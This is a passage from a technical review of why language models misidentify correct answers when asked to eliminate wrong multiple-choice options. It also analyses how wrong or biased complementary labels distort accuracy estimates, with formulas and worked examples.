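One method does use the model's own statements about what is wrong. Ahn and Yin accept an answer only if the model names it when asked for the correct options and leaves it out when asked for the incorrect ones, reasoning that such an answer is more likely to be correct. The table compares percentages for self-consistency, a standard technique that takes the most common of several sampled answers, with those for this rule, listing self-consistency first.

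| Model | MATH | MathQA | EquInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.1 / 56.4 | 79.5 / 82.0 | 36.4 / 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.7 / 56.8 | 85.3 / 86.6 | 33.9 / 34.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.7 / 26.0 | 42.6 / 43.0 | 16.6 / 16.0 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o improved on all three datasets, though on EquInfer GPT-4 gained only about ten questions out of 1,049 and GPT-4o about six. Llama 3 gained 0.4 points on MathQA and did slightly worse on the other two. Ahn and Yin attribute Llama 3's weak results to its difficulty with instructions, especially negated ones.

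The two-option experiments show why such a rule can help one model and harm another. GPT-3.5 with chain of thought gave the same answer to both requests on 86.0% of CommonsenseQA questions, and both replies were right on 82.5%. When its two replies agreed, they were therefore right 96% of the time, compared with 93.7% for direct answers. For LLaMA-2 13B without chain of thought, the same calculation gives 75%, well below its 85.8% for direct answers. That model usually named the correct option as incorrect, so checking its answers against the second request mostly rejected correct ones.

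Even for GPT-3.5, agreement between its two replies is more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for answering every question. When the replies disagreed, the direct answer was right 80% of the time, so the best policy would be to keep it, which would leave overall accuracy the same as without the second prompt. Elimination can improve accuracy more when a question has more than two options. Ahn and Yin's direct prompt asks for the correct "ones", so a model may name several candidates, which its list of incorrect options can then narrow down.

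### Elimination without being asked

Models may also eliminate options while answering directly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) estimates how much this contributes to multiple-choice scores. It gives models groups of questions that share a pool of answers, so ruling out a few implausible options no longer settles a question. Six models with ordinary multiple-choice accuracy above 80% lost at most 14 points, while five below 77% lost between 15 and 24. The paper concludes that the weaker models had gained more from elimination. But the pool also contains more plausible wrong answers, so the loss reflects both the harder choice and any effect of elimination.

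Elimination can be seen more directly in models' written reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed models the options without the question and told them to use any strategy necessary to pick the answer. They sorted the strategies in 180 reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model. One recurring strategy was to discard inaccurate options. In one trace, the model dismissed an option because spiders eat insects, not grass.

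Traces with this strategy were not significantly more likely to end in a wrong answer, but traces with superficial cues were. This suggests that models can reject options sensibly when they choose for themselves which ones to reject. However, a model that can't see the question can do little except examine the options, and a false statement about spiders is easier to reject than a plausible distractor. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the traces passed three checks for such a difference.

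Newer models also use elimination in a puzzle that isn't multiple choice. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models a set of on/off variables and a record of trials, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model can test the possible pairs one by one, or use each trial to rule out the pairs that contradict it. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, but increasingly ruled pairs out as the number of variables grew. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86% of a test sample.

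The shift depended on how many pairs each trial could rule out. Eight variables form 28 pairs. Suppose the outcome is positive only when both variables in the pair are on, and a positive trial has four variables on. The pair must be among those four, which leaves six possible pairs. If the outcome is instead positive when exactly one of the two is on, the same trial leaves 16. The DeepSeek models used elimination less often under the second rule, and the Qwen models almost never used it. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, stayed close to perfect accuracy under both rules.

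In this puzzle, the model can rule out a pair by checking whether it contradicts a recorded trial. Rejecting a plausible distractor in a commonsense question usually requires judging which option fits better.

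## Why models name the correct option as wrong

Balepur and colleagues looked for causes by reading 50 rationales for CommonsenseQA and ARC questions in which one of their three largest models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 70B and Falcon 180B) had eliminated the correct option. They sorted the errors into six types.

| Error type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Misaligned rationale | Argues that the option it eliminates is right, or never explains why it is wrong |
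| Reasoning error | Starts from a false premise or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| No breakdown | Restates its choice without reasons, for example that the Sun has no asteroid belt around it |
| Hallucination | Refers to something absent from the question, such as rejecting "neutral" when the options are +1 and +2 |
| Unsuitable question | Faces a question that Balepur and colleagues consider unfit for elimination |
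| Dataset issue | Faces a faulty question, for example whether a person who is physically competing "releases heat" or "sweats" |

Most of the errors were misaligned rationales or reasoning errors. In one example of a misaligned rationale, the question was whether nucleic acid or carbohydrate is the biomolecule without a carbon-nitrogen bond. The model correctly wrote that carbohydrates consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen and have no nitrogen, which makes carbohydrate the right answer, but it then named carbohydrate as the incorrect option.

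When asked whether sand or grass retains more energy from the Sun, the model rejected sand because it conducts heat poorly. Sand does conduct heat poorly, but that doesn't mean it retains little energy. The model followed the instruction to argue against an option, but its reasoning was faulty.

Balepur and colleagues classed a question about running speed as unsuitable for elimination. Arturo runs 3,000 metres in 10 minutes, and the options for his average speed are 5 and 100 metres per second. The model rejected 5 because the question doesn't give the number of seconds in 10 minutes. The classification is debatable, since a person could eliminate 100 metres per second without any division because nobody can run at that speed, which is 360 kilometres per hour.

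For comparison, Balepur and colleagues read 20 rationales from failed direct answers. Most had reasoning errors, and misaligned rationales were less prominent. This suggests that the models had more trouble understanding what elimination required than what direct answering required. But the samples are small, and a model answering directly can also reason correctly and then pick the wrong option. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports that in about 9% of a Llama model's multiple-choice outputs, the calculation was valid but the model chose the wrong option, for instance after a faulty unit conversion.

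### A habit of giving correct answers

Balepur and colleagues suspect that models are biased towards giving the correct answer. The models' training data probably includes many multiple-choice questions with explanations of the correct option, and far fewer explanations of why another option is wrong. A model trained on such text might name the correct option even when asked for a wrong one.

A habit of this kind would explain why small models scored below chance at elimination. It also fits the models tested, since six of the seven were base models and, in ordinary text, a question is usually followed by its answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises earlier work by Truong and colleagues, who found that larger models often handled negation no better than smaller ones, or handled it worse, and that only training to follow instructions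 eased the problem.

However, Balepur and colleagues present the link to training data as speculation. They did not count explanations of wrong options in any training set, or train a model on more of them to see whether its eliminations improved. They suggest training models on elimination rationales. If that improved eliminations, it would show that models can learn the task, but would not prove that a shortage of such examples caused the original failures.

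The habit also can't explain errors like the one about sand, where the model argued against the option it rejected. GPT-3.5, which was trained to follow instructions, still rejected options that it chose when answering directly.

### Trouble with negation

A request for the "incorrect" answer is a negated request, and language models have long made errors with negation. Ahn and Yin tested whether this explains the inconsistency they found between requests for correct and incorrect options. They gave their six models CONDAQA, a reading test about negated statements, and found a correlation of 0.67 between the models' error rates and their average inconsistency scores.

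Ahn and Yin take this as confirmation that the inconsistency is closely related to difficulty with negation, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation has a p-value of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.96. Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so scores can correlate even between tests that have little in common.

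There is better evidence that negation still causes errors in current models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid would be a suitable reply. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

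The models were more likely to exclude their own earlier answer when they had been more confident in it. If they used that answer to work out what to exclude, they should have done this less often when confident. Missing knowledge is also a poor explanation, since it would cause the most errors where confidence is low. Similarly, most of GPT-3.5's wrongful eliminations were on questions it could answer correctly when asked directly.

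Yoon and colleagues then examined how negation changes the computation inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that the model handles negation by weakening its retrieval of the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for a question about capitals. If the weakening is too slight, the model still gives the original answer. It also tends to do so when that answer is itself the favoured alternative.

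In many of the failures, negation affected the model's computation, but too weakly to change its answer. Signs of this appeared in the model's attention heads, which draw information from earlier words in the prompt. One head normally put about 36% of its attention on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". That share fell to 8.6% when the model handled negation successfully, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Artificially strengthening the changes that negation causes made the model change its answer in about 42% of the failed cases.

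This evidence comes from questions without answer options, and people rarely ask what is not the capital of a country. A model might reasonably treat the negation as a typing error and answer the more usual question. An elimination prompt makes this less likely because it states the task explicitly and lists the options. Yoon and colleagues also built a version that asked for an incorrect option, but left it out of the final dataset. Their results cover only "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and a model may process the word "incorrect" differently.

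Many of the misaligned rationales that Balepur and colleagues found came from questions that were already negative, such as "What would Grace not do?". To eliminate an option, the model must find something that Grace would do, which involves a double negation. The carbohydrate question has the same structure. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Double negation could make elimination harder, but most elimination questions don't contain it. Balepur and colleagues also found misaligned rationales when models answered negated questions directly, where the only negation is in the question.

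### Distractors that only a solution can refute

For some questions, such as "What is 2+2*2?", a model can reliably reject a wrong option only by solving the problem. This explains why elimination has no advantage on such questions, but not why it does worse than direct answering. A model that solves the problem can reject every option that differs from its solution, so it would eliminate as accurately as it answers. Any additional errors must occur because the model doesn't solve the problem first, or because it solves it but still names the correct option as wrong.

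The chain-of-thought examples in the two-option experiments discouraged models from solving the question first. On ARC, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B lost far fewer points at elimination than the version without built-in reasoning, which suggests that solving first helps with elimination. The two versions also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of solving first.

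This explanation also cannot account for the main results of Balepur and colleagues, who used commonsense and science questions. It is easy to reject "the Moon" as the location of Chicago, or a hockey game as a place where excitement is not allowed. Their models often failed on questions of this type, where arguing against the distractor required no calculation.

### Surface features of the options

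A model may also judge options by features unrelated to their truth, such as their length or letter. The preference for longer descriptions in image questions is one example. Atabuzzaman and colleagues traced how this preference develops inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B by converting the model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the four options. They used 200 bird questions on which the correct description was shorter than the distractors.

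In the early layers, the options were about equally probable. On the 144 questions that the model eventually got wrong, the late layers gave each long distractor an average probability of 0.31 and the correct option only 0.10. The model apparently relies more on length when the image is less clear. Blurring the images widened the gap in accuracy between long and short correct options from 66.8 to 72 percentage points on bird questions without species names.

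These measurements come from direct answering, so they show how a model misjudges an option but don't explain why it does worse at elimination. A model that rates short descriptions as implausible will pass over a short correct option when it answers directly and reject it when it eliminates. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues asked models to reject options, the models tended to keep the long ones. They were using length as a sign of correctness, which is a different error from misreading the instruction.

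With two options, a model that always replies "A" names the same option as both correct and incorrect on every question. It would still score about 50% on both tasks, because A was the correct option on roughly half of the questions in each of Balepur and colleagues' datasets. Letter preference alone therefore can't explain LLaMA-2 13B's elimination score of 26.6% on CommonsenseQA.

### What changes the behaviour

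Ahn and Yin tried two remedies on GPT-4 with the MATH problems, and both lowered its inconsistency score. One gave the model the reasoning it had written when it produced each candidate answer. The other added a sentence to the request for incorrect options, reminding the model that incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones.

The second remedy is more informative about the cause. The added sentence contains no information about the mathematics, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4 had not always applied the instruction properly. But the sentence also suggests a procedure: find the correct options and list all the others. This would produce more complete lists, which lower the inconsistency score even if the model rejects the correct option just as often. The effect of supplying the reasoning is even harder to interpret, because the reasoning could help GPT-4 judge the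 candidates as well as understand the request.

In the two-option experiments, chain of thought usually made the LLaMA-2 models better at elimination, but it made every Falcon model worse. The failed rationales suggest why it can help or hurt. Writing out an argument may keep the model focused on the request, but it also gives the model a chance to introduce a bad premise, or to argue for an option and then label it incorrect.

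Training can have a larger effect. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences further from the original answer when a question is negated, with the largest shifts where it had been most confident. On questions from PopQA, the training dataset, the model changed its answer 96.6% of the time when the question was negated, up from 58.1%. On five other datasets, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed, so the model had not simply become less likely to give correct answers.

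Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the rates about as much, but partly because the model learned to keep giving the same few alternatives. When the alternative it gave most often was also the answer it had to avoid, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% before training. A model trained on elimination could similarly improve its score by learning which kinds of option are usually wrong, so a test would need distractors that don't share such features.

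### Separating misreading from misjudgement

A model can eliminate the correct option because it misjudges the option, or because it judges the option correctly but fails to follow the instruction in its reply. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these causes in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They had models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. They kept the question and answer the same and changed only the instruction. One version asked whether the answer was incorrect. Others still asked whether it was correct but reversed the meanings of the replies, so that "No", for example, meant that the answer was correct.

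Jang and colleagues also estimated the model's judgement from its internal state just before it replied. They fitted this estimate under the ordinary instruction and removed the parts of the internal state that vary with how the model has to reply. The table compares the model's actual replies with this estimate. Each figure is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first row is calculated from the average drops they report.

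| Instruction | Model's reply | Internal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? ("Yes" means correct) | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "No" means correct | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| "False" means correct | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| "0" means correct | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The replies became much less reliable when the question was about incorrectness, while the internal estimate hardly changed. In many cases, the model still contained information about whether the answer was correct, but the reply didn't reflect it. Halfway through the network, even an estimate without the correction worked about equally well under the ordinary and negated questions, and the difference appeared in the later layers.

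Negative wording in the question can't be the whole problem, since reversing the meanings of "Yes" and "No" hurt performance at least as much. Using "0" to mean correct had little effect, possibly because the ordinary meaning of "0" conflicts less strongly with the instruction than those of "No" and "False". Elimination creates a similar conflict, because the model has to give the letter of an option it would normally avoid.

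Misjudgement is still part of the problem, because the model's internal estimate is far from perfect. Jang and colleagues tested judgements of one answer at a time, so their results don't show how often the same failure occurs when a model chooses among several options. Even when a signal can be read from inside a model, the model may not use it as a judgement.

A direct test on multiple-choice questions could vary the wording and the task separately:

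| | Without negative wording | With negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct option | "Which option is correct?" | "Which option should you not cross out?" |
| Choose the wrong option | "Which option should you cross out?" | "Which option is incorrect?" |

Suppose that on two-option questions a model scores 90% when asked which option is correct and 75% when asked which is incorrect. If it scores 90% when asked which option to cross out, the word "incorrect" is causing the lower score. If it scores 75% there too, the model has trouble rejecting an option, however the request is worded.

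A researcher could take the questions on which the model rejected the correct option and use a fresh prompt for each option to ask, "Is this option correct?" If the model answers yes for the correct option and no for the distractor, it can judge both and must have made its mistake in carrying out the elimination. If it answers no for the correct option, it has misjudged that option. The researcher would need to run each prompt several times, because a model whose answers change at random will sometimes appear to have misread an instruction.

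## How wrongly eliminated answers distort an accuracy estimate

When a rejection serves as a label for scoring an AI system, a wrong rejection distorts the score. Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy from specialists' rejections with a formula that assumes every rejection is correct. Their specialists are human, but a wrong rejection by a model judge would have the same effect.

### How rejections become an accuracy estimate

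Suppose each question has K options and a specialist has ruled out one of them. The tested system answers every question and avoids the ruled-out option on a share *q* of them. A wrong answer often avoids that option too, so *q* is not the system's accuracy. With four options, a system that gets every question wrong still avoids the ruled-out option two thirds of the time.

Let A be the system's true accuracy. When the system is right, it can't have picked the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K−1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out that same option with probability 1/(K−1). The system therefore picks the ruled-out option on a share of questions

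1 − *q* = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)*q* − (K − 2).

Each time the system picks a ruled-out option, the formula counts K−1 errors to make up for the errors the labels miss. If a system does this on 67 of 1,000 four-option questions, the formula gives an estimate of about 3 × 67 = 201 errors, or 80% accuracy.

The same factor of K−1 appears in the formula Ishida and colleagues derived in 2017 for training classifiers. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) extended that formula to any loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Yin and colleagues show that their estimate is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

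The derivation assumes that the ruled-out option is drawn uniformly at random from the wrong options. Yin and colleagues ensure this by choosing at random which specialist to ask, so nobody decides which option to reject. They warn that asking people for the "most plausible wrong option" would violate this assumption.

Complementary labels also give a less precise estimate than the same number of ordinary labels, because they miss most errors and the formula multiplies the rest. To match the precision of ordinary labels, a researcher needs

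1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many. With four options and an accuracy of 0.8, that is 3.5 times. An estimate from 300 ordinary labels would have a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 2.3 percentage points. With 300 complementary labels it would be 4.3 points, and 1,050 would bring it back to 2.3.

An accuracy estimate based on labels that each rule out one wrong option needs more labels to be as precise as one based on ordinary labels, which give the correct answer. The ratio rises with the number of options and falls as the system's accuracy rises. It is 11 with ten options and an accuracy of 0.8, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2. If some ordinary labels are available, Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one.

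### Validation with generated labels

Yin and colleagues involved no specialists in their experiments and generated every complementary label from the gold answer, so each label is correct unless the dataset's gold answer is wrong.

They first tested the formula on four benchmarks, using GPT-4.1-nano for the mathematics questions and GPT-5-nano for the other three. The table shows the percentage accuracy measured with all the gold answers, alongside three estimates, each averaged over three runs. The first estimate uses 300 complementary labels. The second uses enough complementary labels to match the precision of 300 ordinary ones. The third combines 300 ordinary labels with K−1 times as many complementary ones. For GPQA, all three use 120 in place of 300.

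| Benchmark | Options | All gold answers | Few complementary labels | Matched precision | Both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 4 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| MATH, chain of thought | 5 | 83.9 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 83.9 |

The estimates from few complementary labels are less reliable than they look in this table. On MMLU-Pro, their standard deviation across the three runs was 12.5 points, so the average of 77.0 was close to the true figure partly by luck. Using enough complementary labels to match the precision of ordinary labels reduced the standard deviation to 2.2 points. The combined estimate was the closest on average, 1.4 points from the full measurement, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone.

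Yin and colleagues then used two tasks in which each option corresponds to a field of expertise. One is to identify a Japanese company's industry, out of 16, from its financial report, and the other is to assign medical abstracts to disease categories. They call this a real-world evaluation, but they again generated the labels, because collecting them from specialists would have cost too much.

They also describe converting each question into rejections of all its K−1 wrong options, which together reveal the correct answer. A wrong answer matches exactly one of these rejections and a right answer matches none, so the formula returns ordinary accuracy on those questions. If the second experiment was run as described, it doesn't test how well the method works when a question has only one rejection.

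The first experiment is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions hold. Neither experiment shows how often a real specialist would rule out the correct answer, or what would happen to the estimate. (Yin and colleagues also used generated labels to guide an automated search for better AI systems.)

### When the label names the correct answer

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may give uncertain or biased answers and cite research on noisy complementary labels, but they don't calculate how such answers would affect their estimate. The calculation below extends their formula and is not from their paper.

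Let ε be the label error rate, the share of complementary labels that name the correct option, and let A₁ be the tested system's accuracy on those mislabelled questions. On a mislabelled question, the system picks the ruled-out option exactly when it is right, which happens with probability A₁. Let A₀ be its accuracy on the other questions, where the labels are still uniform draws from the wrong options. The share of questions on which the system picks the ruled-out option is then

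1 − *q* = εA₁ + (1 − ε)(1 − A₀)/(K − 1).

Multiplying this by K−1 and subtracting it from 1 gives the estimate. Since overall accuracy is A = εA₁ + (1 − ε)A₀, the result simplifies to

estimate = A + ε(1 − KA₁).

The bias is therefore ε(1 − KA₁). If K is 4, the system is 80% accurate on both kinds of question, and 10% of the labels are wrong, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.10 × (1 − 3.2) = 0.58.

Of 1,000 questions, 100 are mislabelled, meaning that the ruled-out option is the correct answer. The system answers 80 of these correctly and so picks the ruled-out option. It gets 180 of the other 900 wrong and picks the ruled-out option on a third of these, or 60. The formula multiplies the total of 140 by three, which gives an estimate of 420 errors. The system made only 200, so the accuracy estimate is 22 points too low.

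Ordinary labels are less sensitive to mistakes. If 10% of them named a random wrong option as correct, the same system would have a measured accuracy of about 73%. The multiplication by K−1 makes the difference, since it applies to right answers that the labels reject as well as to real errors. More options therefore make the bias worse. The table gives the expected estimate for a system that is 80% accurate on every kind of question:

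| Label error rate | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 78% | 73% |
| 2% | 76% | 66% |
| 5% | 69% | 45% |
| 10% | 58% | 10% |

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias. With four options and a 1% label error rate, the bias stays at 2.2 points while the standard error falls from 2.4 points with 1,000 complementary labels to 0.7 with 10,000. The estimate therefore looks more certain without being more accurate. The guarantees Yin and colleagues prove for their estimate cover only the random error.

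Wrongly eliminated answers can also make the estimate too high. If the system fails on every mislabelled question, A₁ is 0 and the estimate rises by ε, from 0.80 to 0.90 in the example. This could happen if the questions that mislead the specialist also mislead the system. The ruled-out option on those questions is the correct answer, which the system never picks, so its errors there are not counted. The two effects cancel when A₁ equals 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess. The estimate is too low for any system that does better than guessing on the mislabelled questions.

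People do make such errors, even on easy tasks. For *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to label small photographs of things like birds and trucks. Each worker saw an image with four randomly drawn class names and chose one that didn't fit. Workers mistakenly chose the correct class 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the dataset, and 3.9% of the time on the ten-class dataset derived from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. At that 3.9% rate, if the other labels were spread evenly over the incorrect classes, a system with 80% accuracy would have an estimated accuracy of about 52%.

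A specialist judging their own field may be more careful than a crowdworker, but to keep the bias for this system within two points, the label error rate would have to be below 0.9% with four options and below 0.3% with ten.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If label errors are independent of whether the system is right, A₁ equals A and the expected estimate is A(1 − Kε) + ε. Solving for A gives a corrected estimate:

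A = (estimate − ε)/(1 − Kε).

In the example, (0.58 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.80, as it should be.

The correction fails when ε is 1/K, because its denominator is then zero. With four options, this happens when a quarter of the labels rule out the correct option. The other three quarters are spread evenly over the three wrong options, so every option is equally likely to be ruled out and the labels contain no information about the answer. The expected uncorrected estimate is then 25%, regardless of the system's true accuracy.

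When a model eliminates the correct answer on more than 1/K of questions with K options, better systems receive lower accuracy estimates. In the first round of elimination on CommonsenseQA without chain of thought, LLaMA-2 13B removed the correct option from 54% of the five-option questions, above the 20% limit. If its other eliminations were spread evenly over the wrong options, using its eliminations as labels would rank systems in reverse order of accuracy.

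A constant error rate ε below 1/K preserves the expected ranking of systems, since the expected estimate still rises with accuracy. With four options and an ε of 0.10, systems with accuracies of 80% and 70% have expected estimates of 58% and 52%. A researcher who only wants to know which system is better may not need the correction, but random error can hide the difference more easily because the gap has shrunk from ten points to six.

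Errors that depend on the system can reverse the ranking. Suppose the weaker system gets only 20% of the mislabelled questions right. Its expected estimate is then 0.70 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.72, above the stronger system's 0.58. A system that shares the labeller's mistakes therefore has an advantage.

Correcting the bias also makes the estimate less precise. For the same precision, the corrected estimate in the example needs about 5.4 times as many complementary labels as it would if they were error-free, or nearly 19 times as many labels as ordinary scoring. The corrected estimate also depends heavily on ε. If the true rate is 10%, a researcher who believes it is 8% will get a corrected accuracy of 74%, and one who believes it is 12% will get 88%.

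Measuring ε well enough can take more gold answers than measuring accuracy directly. Checking 300 labels against gold answers would give ε a standard error of 1.7 points, which alone contributes a standard error of about 6.4 points to the corrected accuracy. Scoring the system directly on the same 300 gold answers would give a standard error of only 2.3 points. The correction is more useful when people can check a rejection without knowing the full answer, as a second cardiologist could.

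A more general published correction allows different error rates for different classes. It uses a transition matrix, a table whose entry in row *j* and column *k* is the probability that an item of class *j* gets the complementary label *k*. The diagonal entries are the label error rates. Under the assumptions of Yin and colleagues, the diagonal is zero and every other entry is 1/(K−1).

Wang and colleagues estimate a classifier's error rate from complementary labels with a formula that uses the inverse of this matrix. Their formula reduces to the correction above when every class has the same error rate and the remaining labels are uniform. At ε = 1/K all the rows are identical, so the matrix has no inverse.

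They also tried their formula with the crowdworkers' labels, which were real human rejections. For ten training methods on four datasets, they used it to choose the learning rate, a training setting, then made the same choice with an equal number of ordinary labels. In all 40 comparisons, the formula led to a less accurate classifier than the ordinary labels did, by 0.3 to 10.6 points on average. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and random error may explain more of the loss than bias does.

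### When the judge chooses which option to reject

An estimate can be badly wrong even if every label is correct. Suppose each four-option question has one absurd option, which a judge always rejects and the tested system never picks. Then *q* is 1, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 1 − 2 = 100%, even if the system guesses among the other three options and is right only a third of the time.

A judge that always rejects the most tempting wrong option causes the opposite error. If a system with 80% accuracy picks that option whenever it is wrong, it picks the ruled-out option on 20% of questions and its estimated accuracy is 40%. In general, let *r* be the probability that the label names the system's answer when that answer is wrong. With no label errors,

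estimate = 1 − (K − 1)*r*(1 − A).

The formula is right when *r* is 1/(K−1), which a uniform random draw guarantees. If the judge chooses freely, *r* can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It can also differ between systems, because it depends on which wrong answers each system gives, and this makes the ranking of systems unreliable too.

Shuffling the options doesn't remove this bias. It places the absurd option at A, B, C and D equally often, so the judge rejects each letter equally often, but the judge is still rejecting the option that the system never picks. A check on how often each letter is ruled out would therefore miss the bias. Both the option the judge considers and its position have to be chosen at random.

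When label errors and free choice occur together, their effects on the estimate can partly cancel. Suppose a judge rejects an absurd option on 90% of questions and the correct one on the other 10%. If a system is 80% accurate on both groups, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%, which is close to the truth. But a system that is 50% accurate on both gets a higher estimate, 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. This happens because neither system picks the absurd options, so each picks a ruled-out option only when it answers correctly.

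Human labellers do have such preferences. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people tend to rule out options that are familiar or clearly different from the right one. Someone labelling a picture of a meerkat might say "not a monkey" because they know monkeys better than prairie dogs, and a handwritten 3 is more likely to get the label "not 1" than "not 8". Similarly, the crowdworkers studied by Wang and colleagues often rejected vehicle names for animals and animal names for vehicles.

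When training a classifier, the crowdworkers' uneven choice among wrong classes matters less than their label errors. One standard method reached 64.2% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR images with generated labels, but 34.8% with the crowdworkers' labels. Accuracy rose towards 64.2% as Wang and colleagues removed the incorrect labels, while the uneven choice made little difference. A loss function designed for noisy complementary labels had the lowest accuracy of any method on the crowdworkers' labels, at 20.2%.

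Despite that finding, the bias can distort an accuracy estimate. A classifier can learn from uneven labels because each correct rejection excludes a class. But the estimate depends on how often the rejected option matches a system's wrong answer, and a preference for obvious rejections changes that frequency.

Bias can even help training if the method accounts for it. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to choose complementary labels and deliberately limited its choice to four classes for each group of similar images. With these labels instead of error-free uniform ones, the accuracy of a method that uses the transition matrix rose from 65.0% to 81.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.5% to 46.7% on a version with 100 classes. But the accuracy of a method built on the unbiased formula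 for uniform labels fell from 57.4% to 45.7% on CIFAR-10.

Mai and colleagues attribute the gains to how much information each label gives. If images of birds can only get four particular complementary labels, seeing one of those labels makes "bird" more likely and many other classes less likely. A complementary label chosen uniformly at random among 100 classes rules out one class and gives almost no information about the other 99.

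A researcher has to know the transition matrix to benefit from the bias. Yu and colleagues estimate it from a few examples whose class is obvious, for instance ten per class, and Mai and colleagues used five gold answers per class. *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates* (2022) warns that the true matrix may be impossible to obtain in practice.

Even a known matrix may not be enough, because Yu and colleagues' proof that their method finds the best classifier requires the matrix to have an inverse. Suppose there are four classes and a judge labels every item from the first three as "not class 4". The first three rows of the matrix are then identical, so it has no inverse, and the labels can't show whether a system confuses those three classes with one another.

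Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty because their options have no fixed classes. Unlike "not cardiovascular", which means the same thing for every patient, "not B" rules out a different answer on each question. Neither a matrix for the letters nor the check on shuffled letters would detect the preference for absurd options. A correction would need the probability of each rejection on each question.

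If a researcher knew those probabilities and the labels had no errors, they could correct the estimate by counting 1/*p* errors each time a system picked the option the judge ruled out, where *p* is the probability that the judge would rule out that option. With a uniform draw from the wrong options, *p* is 1/(K−1) and the count is K−1, as in the original formula. If the judge had a one-in-four chance of ruling out the option, the count would be four. But if the judge would never rule out a certain wrong option, no weight can recover the errors a system makes by picking it, however many labels the judge provides.

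## Using model judges to supply complementary labels

In the elimination experiments, language models had to pick a wrong option, list all the wrong ones, or reject options until one was left. Yin and colleagues instead ask their specialists whether one randomly drawn option is the answer. The experiments therefore don't measure the false-rejection rate β or the false-acceptance rate α that a model judge would have on this question.

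Some of their findings still apply. A judge that doesn't know enough about a question will misjudge its options however the request is worded, and a preference for long options could make it reject a short correct one. The judge is less likely to misread the request, because "Is the answer C?" contains no word such as "incorrect" to overlook. When Jang and colleagues had models judge one answer at a time, the replies were most reliable with this kind of plain wording. Errors also can't accumulate over rounds, because the judge assesses only one option.

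### Who chooses the option

Yin and colleagues randomly choose which option the judge considers, so correct replies rule out each wrong option equally often, as the accuracy formula requires.

Kawamoto and Uchida (2023), in *Q&A Label Learning*, study a more general version. Earlier work had assumed a probability distribution for complementary labels without saying how to collect labels that follow it. Kawamoto and Uchida instead derive the distribution from a labelling procedure. In one form, a program draws a random set of classes and the annotator says whether the item's class is among them. Yin and colleagues use this procedure with a single class. A larger set can be more informative. With four options, asking "Is it A or C?" always leaves two candidates, while asking "Is it C?" usually leaves three.

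The derivation assumes that the annotator has one class in mind and answers every question in line with it. A doctor who thinks a patient has pneumonia will say "yes" to pneumonia and "no" to everything else. A language model that gets a fresh prompt for each option may say "yes" to two of them or to none, so a researcher has to measure α and β separately.

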